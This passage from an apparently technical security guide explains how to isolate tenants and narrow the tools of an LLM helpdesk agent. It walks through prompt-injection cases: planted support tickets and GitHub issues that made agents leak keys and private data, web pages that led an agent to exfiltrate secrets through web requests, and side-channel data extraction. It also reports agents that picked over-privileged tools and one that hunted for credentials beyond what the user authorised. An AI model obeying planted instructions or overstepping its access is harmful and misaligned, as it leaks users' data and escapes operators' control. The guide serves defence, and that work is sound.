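Even when the filter removes every hidden passage, the hidden data may affect search time or the scores of the results the user can see. Arceo and Narsing exclude such side channels from their guarantees. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) shows how much an attacker can learn through them.

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has a feature called row-level security that hides rows a user may not read. The helpdesk's customer database may well use it. For speed, PostgreSQL sometimes finds the rows that match a query before it applies the access rule. A query that matches only hidden rows then returns the same empty result as a query that matches nothing, but takes slightly longer because PostgreSQL has to check the rows it found.

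Earlier researchers had used this delay to test whether a particular value was present. Espiritu and Cash asked about ranges of values, which lets an attacker halve the possibilities with every answer. About 30 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one nine-digit number among a billion. On an invented hospital database with a million patients, a program signed in as a doctor at one clinic recovered 99.99% of the social security numbers in about two and a half hours, using 40 million queries. In a separate test on 100,000 patients, it matched social security numbers, ages and postcodes into complete records in about 75 minutes without an error.

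The delay is much harder to measure when a simpler rule compares each row with a tenant number stored in the session. On an idle server, one round of measurements was right 73% of the time and eight rounds were right 96% of the time. Other users' activity lowered both figures.

The other attack used the search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, which score keyword matches partly by how rare a word is in the whole collection, including documents hidden from the user. A user who adds a document containing some word and then searches for it will see a lower score if hidden documents also contain that word. Autocomplete searches match the beginnings of words, so the attacker can use the same test to work out unknown words letter by letter. With 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron, the program recovered every indexed phrase of up to four words in about six hours. In a sample of ten emails,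 it then joined overlapping phrases into readable passages.

Espiritu and Cash describe the second result as a best case, because nobody else was changing the collection during the attack. Espiritu works for MongoDB, which competes with the products they attacked, but their scripts are public, so others can repeat the work. They notified all three projects in January 2026. Elastic rated the problem low priority, and PostgreSQL and OpenSearch acknowledged the report.

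### When a model gives an attacker the queries

These attacks work only if the attacker can choose the queries, repeat them many times and observe the timing or the scores. The attack on scores also requires adding documents, which helpdesk customers do whenever they open a ticket. Espiritu and Cash consider their attacks strongest when the attacker can send arbitrary queries to the database. They leave open whether an attacker could reconstruct data through an application that offers only fixed query forms.

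Giving a language model a general database or search tool can give an attacker direct query access to such an application, because an attacker who steers the model can influence the queries it writes. If the agent can also run code, a program in its sandbox could repeat a query thousands of times and measure each one from close to the database. An attacker who is a legitimate user of a data-analysis assistant can ask for the queries without injecting anything. Espiritu and Cash did not test language models, so this is an inference from what their attacks require.

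In the redesigned helpdesk, an attacker would find it very hard to detect a tiny delay in the database, because each attempt requires a ticket, the model takes seconds to answer, and the reply arrives by email. The form also limits the planner to 1,440 possible requests for an account with five invoices. Scores could leak more easily than timing. In the Neo4j developer's query, for example, the database returns a score with each passage, and a model that receives scores can repeat them in a reply. Code should remove the scores before the model sees the passages, since the planner needs only the text.

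For PostgreSQL, Espiritu and Cash found a fix that reduced the attacker's accuracy to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Developers sort the database's index by tenant first and write the access rule so that the database can use it in the index lookup. The search then goes straight to one tenant's rows. With only one of the two changes, the attack still worked every time. The fix doesn't suit rules that depend on complicated conditions for each row, and it slows staff searches across all tenants.

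Hiding the scores doesn't prevent every leak either. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) tested attackers who saw only whether a target document appeared among the top results. One account scored 0.598 at detecting whether a document was present, and 20 accounts working together scored 0.814, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. The system added random noise to its scores, but pooling accounts helped to average it out. The attack reveals that a document is present, which is far less than revealing its text, but the existence of a merger contract may itself be secret.

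### Checking inside the search

A large vector index usually links each vector to some of its neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the question instead of comparing the question with every vector. Elastic's *Vector search filtering* explains how a filter works during this search. The index first lists the permitted documents. The search still passes through other tenants' vectors, because they connect the permitted ones, but it adds only permitted vectors to the results. It therefore continues until it has five of the customer's passages, no matter how many other tenants' passages are closer to the question.

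When a filter leaves few documents, comparing the question with every permitted vector is faster than passing through unusable ones, and it gives exact results. Elastic's rule of thumb is to do this when fewer than 10,000 documents pass the filter, and Elasticsearch switches automatically when the filter is restrictive enough. An average helpdesk tenant has 2,000 passages, so the search makes 2,000 comparisons instead of fetching thousands of other tenants' passages. Only a few large tenants would need the linked index. Elastic also introduced a way to skip vectors that fail the filter, and in its test with 2% of vectors passing, searches took 55% as long as before.

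It is easy to put the customer filter in the wrong place. In Elasticsearch, a filter inside the vector-search clause limits the search, while the same filter outside the clause is applied to the results afterwards. Both versions return only the right customer's text, so a test for leaks passes either way. The only visible difference is that small customers have missing answers when the filter is outside the clause.

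The protection also depends on the type of search. According to Elastic, its document-level security limits a vector search before the results are chosen. Espiritu and Cash extracted text despite the same feature in keyword search, where the word statistics still included hidden documents. Many applications combine both kinds of search, so a reviewer needs to check each one.

### Separate indexes and access-aware indexes

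If each customer has a separate index, a search never touches another customer's vectors. Espiritu and Cash say that this closes the side channels they describe entirely. Separate indexes also make a developer's mistake less dangerous, because a search that doesn't name an index returns an error, while a search of a shared index without the customer filter still runs and returns every customer's passages.

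*Succeeding at Scale* (2026) describes a design of this kind, where each tenant has its own document index but all share one embedding model. A tenant can train a small add-on to the model on its own past searches, which improves the ranking without changing stored vectors. The helpdesk would have to create, back up and upgrade 1,000 indexes, but each would hold only 2,000 passages, so most could be plain lists that the search reads from start to finish.

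Separate indexes store shared documents more than once. If the helpdesk company's own manuals fill 500 passages, copying them into every customer's index adds 500,000 passages, a quarter of the current total. The application can avoid this by keeping public material in one extra index and searching it together with the customer's own index.

Sharing is harder to handle inside one large customer, where departments can read overlapping sets of documents. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) compares two extremes. A single index for everyone stores each vector once, but most of each search is wasted on vectors the user may not read. An index for each role avoids that waste but stores a vector again for every role that can read it. The paper describes the waste with an inflation factor, the number of vectors in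 an index divided by the number the user may read, which is 1,000 for the helpdesk's shared index. A linked index usually keeps 5 to 10 times as many candidates as it needs to return. The paper's cost model multiplies that by the inflation factor, which gives 25,000 to 50,000 candidates for five passages from the helpdesk's index.

Their system, VEDA, takes a middle course in four steps:

1. It divides the vectors into blocks according to exactly which roles may read them.
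2. Within a storage limit, it copies blocks into other groups where this saves the most search time, and merges blocks when copying would cost too much storage.
3. It builds a linked index for each large group and leaves small blocks as plain lists.
4. For each question, it first searches the groups that the user may read in full. It looks deeper into a mixed group only if that group might contain something closer.

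In tests where each query used one role, VEDA was 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as an earlier method called SIEVE and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as one called HoneyBee. But its mixed groups still contain vectors that some users aren't allowed to read, so VEDA has to filter those results, as any shared index does. If tenants share nothing, each block contains only one tenant's passages, and separate indexes do the same job more simply.

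Some researchers have tried to build permission into the vectors, using a secret mathematical transformation for each access policy. The server applies the policy's transformation to the stored passages and to permitted questions, so the two match only when their policies do. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) found that these methods kept policies apart well in normal searches. But a user who obtained a few hundred original vectors along with their transformed versions could recover other originals. With more pairs, the user could also forge questions that matched somebody else's policy. The attack is demanding because getting those pairs would take help from the database operator.

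Such methods can also leak data without an attacker. They can guarantee that permitted passages rank first, but a search for five passages still returns five. If a new customer has only three, the other two belong to somebody else unless code removes them.

### Permissions that change after indexing

A filter uses the permissions stored with the index, which may be out of date. If a customer removes its junior staff's access to a contract on Monday and the index doesn't update until Sunday, the assistant can quote the contract to them for six days. The tenant filter doesn't help, because the contract still belongs to the same tenant.

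OpenFGA describes two ways to limit a search to documents the user may read. If the user can read about 1,000 documents or fewer, the application can request a current list of them before each search and use it as the filter. Longer lists make the user wait, so the application can instead keep a local copy of the permissions, update it from a feed of changes, and filter the search with that copy. It then checks each result against the live permissions to catch withdrawn permissions that the copy still contains.

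Checking the results of a filtered search against live permissions removes few passages. If 1% of the local copy of the permissions is out of date, a search for ten passages loses 0.1 of a passage on average, and OpenFGA's advice to fetch two or three times as many candidates more than makes up for that. But the check can only remove passages, so a document that the customer has just shared stays missing from the results until the local copy updates.

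Changes to the index can also lag. In the index that Das, Devadkar and Godbole built, moving an item from one tenant to another counts as a deletion and an insertion, and both wait in a buffer until the next merge into the main index. They set a limit on how stale a tenant's data could become, but the program checked it only when a merge began. One tenant with a limit of 1,000 reached 1,900. A company that promises to remove documents within an hour should therefore measure how long removal takes.

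The local copy also needs protection, because a list of who may read which document can be revealing even without the documents. FGA's *Best Practices* guide recommends treating such copies as sensitive data and leaving personal details out of the identifiers.

### The helpdesk's search

Combining a limited search with a live check gives the helpdesk the following design:

1. When the application indexes a document, code labels every passage with its tenant and document number, taken from the system that stores the original. Nothing written in the document can change the label.
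2. When a ticket arrives, code identifies the tenant from the sender's verified address. The broker issues a search token that opens only that tenant's index and the index of public manuals.
3. The planner supplies the question, and the search compares it with every passage in both indexes and returns the ten best.
4. Code asks the permission service whether this sender may still read each document, and drops those that fail. If the service doesn't answer, the ticket goes to a person.
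5. Code passes the best five of the remaining passages to the planner, without their scores.

The reader's store of original tickets needs the same tenant limits. It is more exposed than the other store because the reader takes its instructions from whatever the customer writes.

If the check takes the 19 milliseconds that Arceo and Narsing measured, it will add a total of 19 seconds of waiting per day across 1,000 tickets. Moving the existing index will take much longer. Some old passages will have no reliable owner, and the team should leave those out until someone assigns one. If they make up 1% of the index, that is 20,000 passages. The assistant will be missing some answers until those passages have owners.

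Every step depends on the label and on the sender's identity. If staff file a contract under the wrong customer, the search and the live check will both treat it as that customer's document. Arceo and Narsing say their zero-leak result assumes, among other things, that the user is correctly identified and the ownership labels are reliable. The helpdesk team can test the labels by comparing them with the customer named in the text for a few hundred passages from each source. This should reveal a faulty import but may miss single mistakes.

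### Rerankers, caches and shared summaries

Many applications pass search results to a reranker, a slower model that compares each result with the question more closely and reorders them. Code should apply the permission filter before the reranker runs. Otherwise, other customers' passages can take up places in the shortlist the reranker returns, and if the reranker is an outside service, it also receives the text of passages the filter later removes.

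An answer cache saves replies and reuses them when a similar question arrives. If customers share a cache, one who asks "When does our contract renew?" may receive another customer's answer. Developers can prevent this by including the customer's ID in the key that the cache uses to find an answer. However, if 1,000 customers each ask the same question once, the model must then generate 1,000 answers, compared with one for a shared cache.

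The helpdesk can still safely share some answers between customers. Code can check which passages went into the context and mark an answer as shareable only if the model saw only public manuals, with no account records or ticket text. If an attacker's ticket influenced a shared answer, the attacker could send false instructions to every customer who later asked the same question. Saved answers also remain after permissions change, so code should delete a customer's saved answers whenever that customer changes who may read a document.

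Arceo and Narsing point out that saved tool results and conversation histories can leak data in the same way. For example, a long conversation may still contain a passage that the user lost permission to read an hour ago. Their design stores each conversation under its tenant and checks permission again at every turn.

Summaries that combine several customers' documents are the hardest to label. For example, the helpdesk might produce a weekly digest of common problems from every customer's tickets and add it to the index of public manuals. The digest may mention one customer's security breach, and no filter will stop it because it is labelled "public". A summary should be available only to people who are allowed to read all of its sources, which for this digest means the helpdesk's own staff. If the assistant needs to tell customers about a common fault, a member of staff can write a notice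 and add it to the manuals.

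## Replacing general web, shell and database tools with narrow ones

The helpdesk's search now returns only the ticket sender's own documents and the public manuals. However, the planner still has the web-request tool from the first design, and an injected prompt could make the model use it to send out whatever the lookups and the search returned.

A general tool accepts almost any request, such as any web address, any shell command (an instruction to a computer's operating system) or any query in SQL, the language most databases use. One such tool can supply all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, so it belongs in all three lists on the map of sources, stores and channels. A SQL tool can read a customer's message and a table of private data, then write that data into a record the customer can see. A web-request tool can read an attacker's page and pages on the company's internal network,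 then send the internal pages' contents out in the next address it requests.

Developers choose general tools because they take little code and handle requests nobody predicted. They also save context space, since the model has to read a description of every tool it can use. But a short list of narrow tools also takes up little space. GitHub (2025) found that loading 3 to 10 of the most-used tools from its MCP server, instead of all the default tool groups, cut context use by roughly 60% to 90%.

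Some teams add narrow tools and keep the general one as a fallback. This loses much of the benefit, because models tend to choose the more powerful tool even when not under attack. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found this common among mainstream agents, and more common after a temporary tool failure. *FORTIS* (2026) identifies several causes. Models prefer tools with fewer required arguments, treat a request about several items as needing a tool that covers everything, and use a more powerful tool when the ordinary one lacks an optional feature.

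Warning the model about powerful tools helps only partly. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models on 544 scenarios, with and without labels in the tool descriptions stating each tool's level of privilege. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. But on most models, they mainly delayed the choice of an over-privileged tool until the model had tried the ordinary ones. A narrow tool that often fails will therefore make the model more likely to choose the general one, so the safest course is to remove the general tool.

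Another common compromise is to make a general tool "read-only", but how much this helps depends on what enforces the limit. Datadog Security Labs found a flaw that let a read-only PostgreSQL connector run arbitrary SQL statements. A database account without write permission is a stronger limit than connector code that checks for writes. Neither stops the tool from reading a hostile message and a private table in the same session.

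### Requests from inside the company's network

The helpdesk's web-request tool runs on the company's servers, so it can open pages that a browser outside the company's network can't reach, such as an administration page that requires no password because only internal machines can connect to it. Security engineers use the term "server-side request forgery" for attacks that exploit this access.

The internal address most valuable to an attacker is often that of the cloud metadata service, which gives programs on a rented machine details about that machine, including temporary credentials for whatever the machine is allowed to do. A model following injected instructions could fetch those credentials and send them to an outside server in its next request. The credential broker doesn't prevent this, because the machine's credentials never pass through it.

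Blocking a list of known internal addresses isn't enough, because an attacker can register an ordinary-looking domain name that points to an internal address or run a public page that redirects to one. A tool that must accept varied addresses should look up the name, check the numerical address it gets, connect to exactly that address, and repeat the check for every redirect. A tool that has one fixed host in its code and refuses redirects avoids most of this work. Some cloud metadata services also require a token that a simple page-fetching tool can't obtain.

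### Whose rights a call carries

Every tool call runs under some account, and the service that receives it usually checks only that account's permissions. The helpdesk's first design ran every lookup under one shared account, which made the assistant a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its access for someone who lacks it.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example of the problem. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one user chose the billing file in that directory. The compiler overwrote the file, although the user did not have permission to modify it.

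*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant for everyone's salaries. The assistant answers because its account can read the personnel database, even though the employee couldn't have opened the database directly. Running each call with the rights of the person asking would prevent this.

Checking the user's rights would not fix indirect injection, because the user has the rights that the author of the planted text lacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who authorises an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email asks for a payment. The assistant passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the restriction to reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because the credential identifies the caller but doesn't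 show that the request came from an email.

A stricter rule would limit a session to data that everyone who wrote text in its context is allowed to see. In the helpdesk, this would restrict the assistant very little, since the customer who wrote the ticket also owns the account the assistant opens. The rule would be much more restrictive for an assistant that works for an employee and reads messages from the public, as in two cases from 2025.

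### The Supabase support ticket

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for application developers and offers an MCP server that connects those databases to AI assistants. In July 2025, Willison (2025) drew attention to a demonstration by the AI security company General Analysis, which used a hypothetical customer-support system built on Supabase. According to Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks*, row-level security limited customers to their own tickets and support staff to tickets assigned to them or their team.

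The developer's assistant had no such limit. It ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and used a database role called service_role, which bypasses row-level security. The attack had three steps:

1. The attacker opened a ticket containing instructions addressed to the assistant.
2. The developer asked the assistant to list the latest tickets, so the assistant read the attacker's text.
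3. The assistant read a private table of keys for outside services and added its contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker could see them.

Everyone in this system had appropriate access rights. The customer's text took effect with the developer's rights because the assistant read it while using the developer's connection. In June 2025, Willison had described a similar demonstration against Atlassian's MCP server, in which instructions in a hostile support ticket ran with the privileges of the employee who asked an AI tool to process it.

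In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase replied that no customer had reported a data leak through the connector and that row-level security stays "fully enforced". The second claim is true only in a narrow sense, because Supabase concedes in the same post that the connector may run with higher privileges and did so in this case. Supabase accepted the main finding, that connecting an agent to a live production database without further safeguards risks a leak.

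Supabase first wrapped query results in text warning the model not to follow instructions inside them, and found that even weaker models then ignored the attack. It also tried classifiers that look for dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and that developers should never connect agents directly to production data. Supabase also acknowledged in its post that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database, so the people who most need this advice will often not follow it.

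Willison points out that a read-only connection stops the assistant from writing the stolen keys into the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, and an attacker could extract the keys through another tool if the developer has connected one. Supabase's documentation recommends read-only mode and limiting the connector to one project, and the addresses its dashboard generates include both settings. A developer who types in the basic address gets neither setting, so the connector can reach every project in the account. The tool that runs raw SQL is on by default.

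The developer of an agent system called Tansive kept the SQL tool and put a check in front of it, as Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* describes. A script analyses each query and allows or refuses it according to the session's role:

- A support engineer may use only the two ticket tables.
- An application developer may use every table except the one containing keys.
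- An operations engineer may read the keys but not the customers' messages.

The operations role has wide access but is the best protected, because it reads no untrusted text. The support role's rules restrict access only by table, so a hostile ticket could still make the assistant copy one customer's messages into another customer's ticket. A general query tool needs limits on rows as well as tables, and a few fixed queries are usually simpler to write and review than a tool with both.

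### One GitHub account, public and private

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which describes an attack on GitHub's MCP server. In the attack, a user has several private repositories and a public one where anyone may file an issue. The server uses the user's account, which can access all of them.

Invariant Labs planted instructions in an issue on a public demonstration repository, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from a made-up user's private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public one. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and a salary. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always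 Allow" and stop watching.

Invariant Labs does not blame GitHub's code and says GitHub can't fix the problem by patching its server. It recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, and has published a rule that allows one repository per session. Code checks the repository named in each call and stops the session if it differs from the one in earlier calls. Under this rule, a developer who wants to copy a fix from a private repository to a public one has to use two sessions or copy it by hand. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but this one takes only a few lines of code.

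GitHub has addressed parts of the attack. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls to public repositories for exposed secrets and blocking those it found. This would stop many keys from leaking, but the scanner wouldn't detect private information such as a salary. In December 2025, GitHub added filters that remove hidden text from issues and pull requests, but these don't stop visible instructions. It also added a "lockdown mode" that hides text written in public repositories by people who don't have permission to change the code.

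Lockdown mode would have hidden the planted issue, but it would also hide most of the bug reports that a maintainer of a popular project wants the agent to read. It is therefore better suited to people who want help working on the code than to those who want help handling bug reports from the public.

Checks like this also have to use the credentials of the person making the request. Docker's *CVE 2026 48529* describes a flaw in lockdown mode on servers with several users. The server used the first user's credentials to look up who could change each repository, then stored the results and reused them for everyone else. It could therefore treat an untrusted author as trusted. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found a related error to be widespread across many MCP servers. Affected servers obtained authorisation once and reused it without tying it to whoever made each call.

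### Building a narrow tool

Both cases show an assistant with permission to use a tool and nothing that judged the particular call. A narrow tool builds that judgment into its handler, the code that runs when the model calls the tool. The procedure has seven steps:

1. **Give the tool one purpose.** "List this customer's unpaid invoices" is a purpose, while "query the billing database" covers too much.
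2. **Fix the host.** Write the server's address into the code, refuse redirects, and offer no argument that changes the destination.
3. **Restrict the arguments.** Accept an item from a list, a date or a number within a range. Avoid free text wherever an outsider could see the argument.
4. **Take the tenant from the logged-in session.** The model should have no field in which to name a customer.
5. **Check permission again in the handler.** Check the same record that the tool is about to open, immediately before opening it.
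6. **Return only the fields the task needs.** An invoice lookup can return a date, an amount and a status without the billing address or card details.
7. **Cap the calls.** Set a limit for each session and another for each customer over a day.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8*, a vulnerability report, describes a flaw in which code checks one record and opens another. Supabase had a separate AI feature for writing SQL, and each request to it named an organisation and a project. The server used the organisation's settings to decide how much data the AI could see, then ran the queries on the project without confirming that it belonged to that organisation. A request could therefore combine one organisation's permissive settings with another's data. The helpdesk would make the same error if its handler checked that a customer may view invoices in general, then fetched the invoice for whatever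 number the model supplied.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used kits for building agents, and of the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three control which tools a model may use, but by default they leave developers to check whether the values in a particular call are permitted. Restricting an argument's format is not enough, because an attacker's account number has the same format as the merchant's.

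Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared model response that called a tool to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change in a simulated shop. An added check called ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on a list the operator had written in advance. ScopeGate runs between the model and the tool, and it refuses any call that fails one of its rules or causes an error. The model can't change the list, because an attacker could otherwise use it to add their own account.

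An early version of ScopeGate was meant to refuse payments above a ceiling, but it allowed a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because any comparison with that value comes out false. The repaired version requires a real number between zero and the ceiling. It refused all 48 prepared tricks, and all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the check and the tests, and 29 attempts is a small sample. The result is still more reassuring than a similar score for a prompt-injection detector, because ScopeGate compares values with a list and doesn't interpret language.

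### How much data an argument can carry

Restricting an argument also limits how much stolen data a call can carry. In a key drawn from capital letters, small letters and digits, each character has 62 possible values and carries log₂ 62, or about 5.95 bits. A 40-character key therefore holds about 238 bits.

A free-text argument can carry the whole key in one call. An argument with 16 permitted values carries log₂ 16, or 4 bits, so the model would need 60 calls to send the key's 238 bits, using a code agreed in advance. A cap of five calls would limit the leak to about 20 bits, leaving an attacker with 2²¹⁸ possible keys, too many to search.

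Narrow arguments protect keys and long documents well, but short facts poorly. A four-digit PIN holds 13.3 bits and can leak in four calls. A contract's renewal date within the coming year holds about 8.5 bits and can leak in three, and whether a customer plans to leave can leak in one.

A cap for each session is also weak alone. An attacker who opens 12 tickets gets 12 sessions of five calls, enough to steal the whole key if it stays the same and every session can read it. The daily limit for each customer makes this harder, although an attacker may have several accounts. Keeping the key out of the context solves the problem for keys, and the capacity limit then protects records.

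The amount of data a tool's argument can carry matters only when an outsider can observe that argument. The planner writes its search questions in free text, but these go to the company's own index, where an attacker can't read them. Limits on arguments should therefore go first on tools that contact other organisations. These limits don't restrict the free text of the reply email.

### The helpdesk's two web tools

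Two narrow tools can replace the web-request tool, one for the status page and one for the online manuals. The manuals are already in the search index, but the online versions may be newer.

| | General web-request tool | Service status | Manual page |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model supplies | Any web address | One of 20 products | One of 200 page numbers |
| What the code contacts | Any server | The company's status page | The company's manual site |
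| What the model receives | The whole page | One of four states and the time of the last update | The article's text, without comments or links |
| Calls allowed per ticket | Unlimited | Two | Three |

When the planner requests the status of the billing portal, the handler confirms that the product is on the list and that the sender's company subscribes to it. The handler then fetches one fixed address and extracts the state and the time. If the page doesn't load or its layout has changed, the handler returns "unknown". It never passes on the description of the fault, because the status page's provider, or anyone who broke into its system, could plant instructions there.

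Two status calls and three manual calls can encode about 35 bits, counting the order of the calls. Those bits go to the company's own sites, so an attacker would also have to read the sites' logs to recover them.

The assistant can no longer open a page that a customer links to, read another company's documentation, or check the status of an outside payment service. When the company launches a product, someone has to add it to the list before the assistant can report on it. If 4% of the 1,000 daily tickets need a page outside the two sites, 40 more tickets a day will go to staff. The team can find out which sites those tickets need and add a third tool if one site comes up often.

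### When a general shell is justified

Some work can't be done with a fixed list of narrow tools. A coding agent has to compile programs, run tests, install components and investigate errors, and nobody can predict every command it will need. Allowing some commands and refusing others doesn't work well, because many harmless-looking commands can run any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request for permission to run a project's set-up script, where approval authorises whatever the script contains.

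Users often grant shell permissions without noticing how broad they are. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule allowing some shell commands. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, such as any Python command, which is nearly as broad.

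For a coding agent, restricting where commands run is more practical than replacing the shell with narrow tools. The agent works in a disposable sandbox with a copy of the code, test data, and no production credentials, and network rules limit what it can contact. A person or an automated test reviews the finished change before it leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of isolation safe but high-maintenance, because developers must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network weakens the isolation.

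Anthropic's alternative, Auto Mode, uses a classifier to decide which actions to block, but some risk remains. In an early test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In one type of case, an agent responded to a login error by searching the machine for other credentials. The sample of 52 is small, but Anthropic says the classifier shouldn't replace careful human review of important infrastructure.

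A general shell is reasonable when the task is open-ended and the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing. The helpdesk meets neither condition, because its tasks fall into 12 categories and it answers questions from private records.

### What people approve

Companies often keep a general tool and ask a person to approve each call. Two academic studies of this approach found better results than Anthropic's study of planted dangerous commands, but under different conditions.

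| Study | Reviewers | Harmful requests shown to each person | Share of harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid professional testers, while coding | One in a session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | Volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | People outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

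Differences in how often harmful requests appeared probably explain part of the gap. When half the requests are harmful, a reviewer soon learns to look for them. The helpdesk, where one ticket in 1,000 might be hostile, is closer to the conditions at Anthropic, where testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Real users show the same habit. According to Anthropic, they approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A plan probably gets more attention because it comes once and covers a whole task, although users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than greater trust in the agent.

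The contents of the prompt also matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless alone. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

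Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions using one of four screens. They approved 55.0% of harmful requests when the screen gave a short description of the action, and 43.3% when it gave the exact details of the call. Adding the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps lowered this to 32.5%. The fourth screen presented the same facts as the log but organised them around a statement of the combined result, such as that the file came from raw invoice rows. Volunteers using it approved 24.2%.

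The difference between the log and the summary might be due to chance. The estimated improvement is 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Giving reviewers more information has a clearer benefit, but the median decision took longer, 33.2 seconds with the summary compared with 16.3 seconds with the short description. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

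*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested standing rules, which could save that time. Some participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants who decided about every action approved only 40%. Some of the unrequested actions were mild, such as calling an airport to confirm a flight, so not every approval was a mistake. But participants with standing rules also approved reading private messages more often, in 17 of 23 cases compared with 12 of 34.

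At the helpdesk, checking all 1,000 daily replies for 33.2 seconds each would take more than nine hours. Most of those replies would be harmless, and reviewers do worst when that is the case. Approval makes more sense for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as a refund or a change to the email address on a customer's account. Checking twenty of these a day would take about 11 minutes.

Code should write the approval request from the call's actual arguments, not the model's description of the call, and the approval should become invalid if any argument changes. The request should also state whether staff can reverse the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. A narrow tool makes this easier, because "refund $40 on this invoice to the card that paid it" is a complete description of the call. If a reviewer approves a fraudulent request, the handler still limits the refund to the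 invoice's amount and the original card.

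## Controlling where data can be sent

The helpdesk's new web tools can contact only the company's own sites, but the assistant still emails a reply to every ticket and writes notes that customers can read. The program that displays these replies and notes may contact other servers when it does so.

A web address can carry stolen data. The server's name is followed by a path, which usually identifies a page, and sometimes by parameters, which are extra values such as a search term. A model fooled by prompt injection can write a customer's renewal date into either one, and the date reaches the server as soon as any program loads the address.

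Some programs load addresses without a click. Browsers and many mail programs fetch images to display them. Chat services such as Slack and Telegram fetch links in messages to create link previews, which show a title and picture. PromptArmor points out that an agent replying through such a service can leak data as soon as its message appears, and found that OpenClaw was exposed to this by default when used through Telegram.

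### The *Silent Egress* experiment

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often a hostile web page could make an agent send out a secret in *Silent Egress*. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, and its context contained made-up secrets. When a user mentioned a web page, the agent automatically loaded it and added its title, description and text to the context. The user always asked for a summary. Instructions planted in the page described sending the secret in a web request as a routine step, and the researchers' server recorded any request that arrived.

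The researchers put the instructions in four different parts of the page, reached the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), and in 95% of those the answer shown to the user looked harmless. A safety check that read only the answer would have missed nearly all the leaks. In 120 runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted the server.

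Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. At least one request arrived in about 77% of the runs that split the secret, compared with 99% of the other runs. By the paper's measure, the first request exposed sensitive data in 26% of the split runs, down from 97%.

Lan and colleagues then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, again with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
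|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction never to obey web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around the page's text | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and markers together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allow-list of four hosts | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

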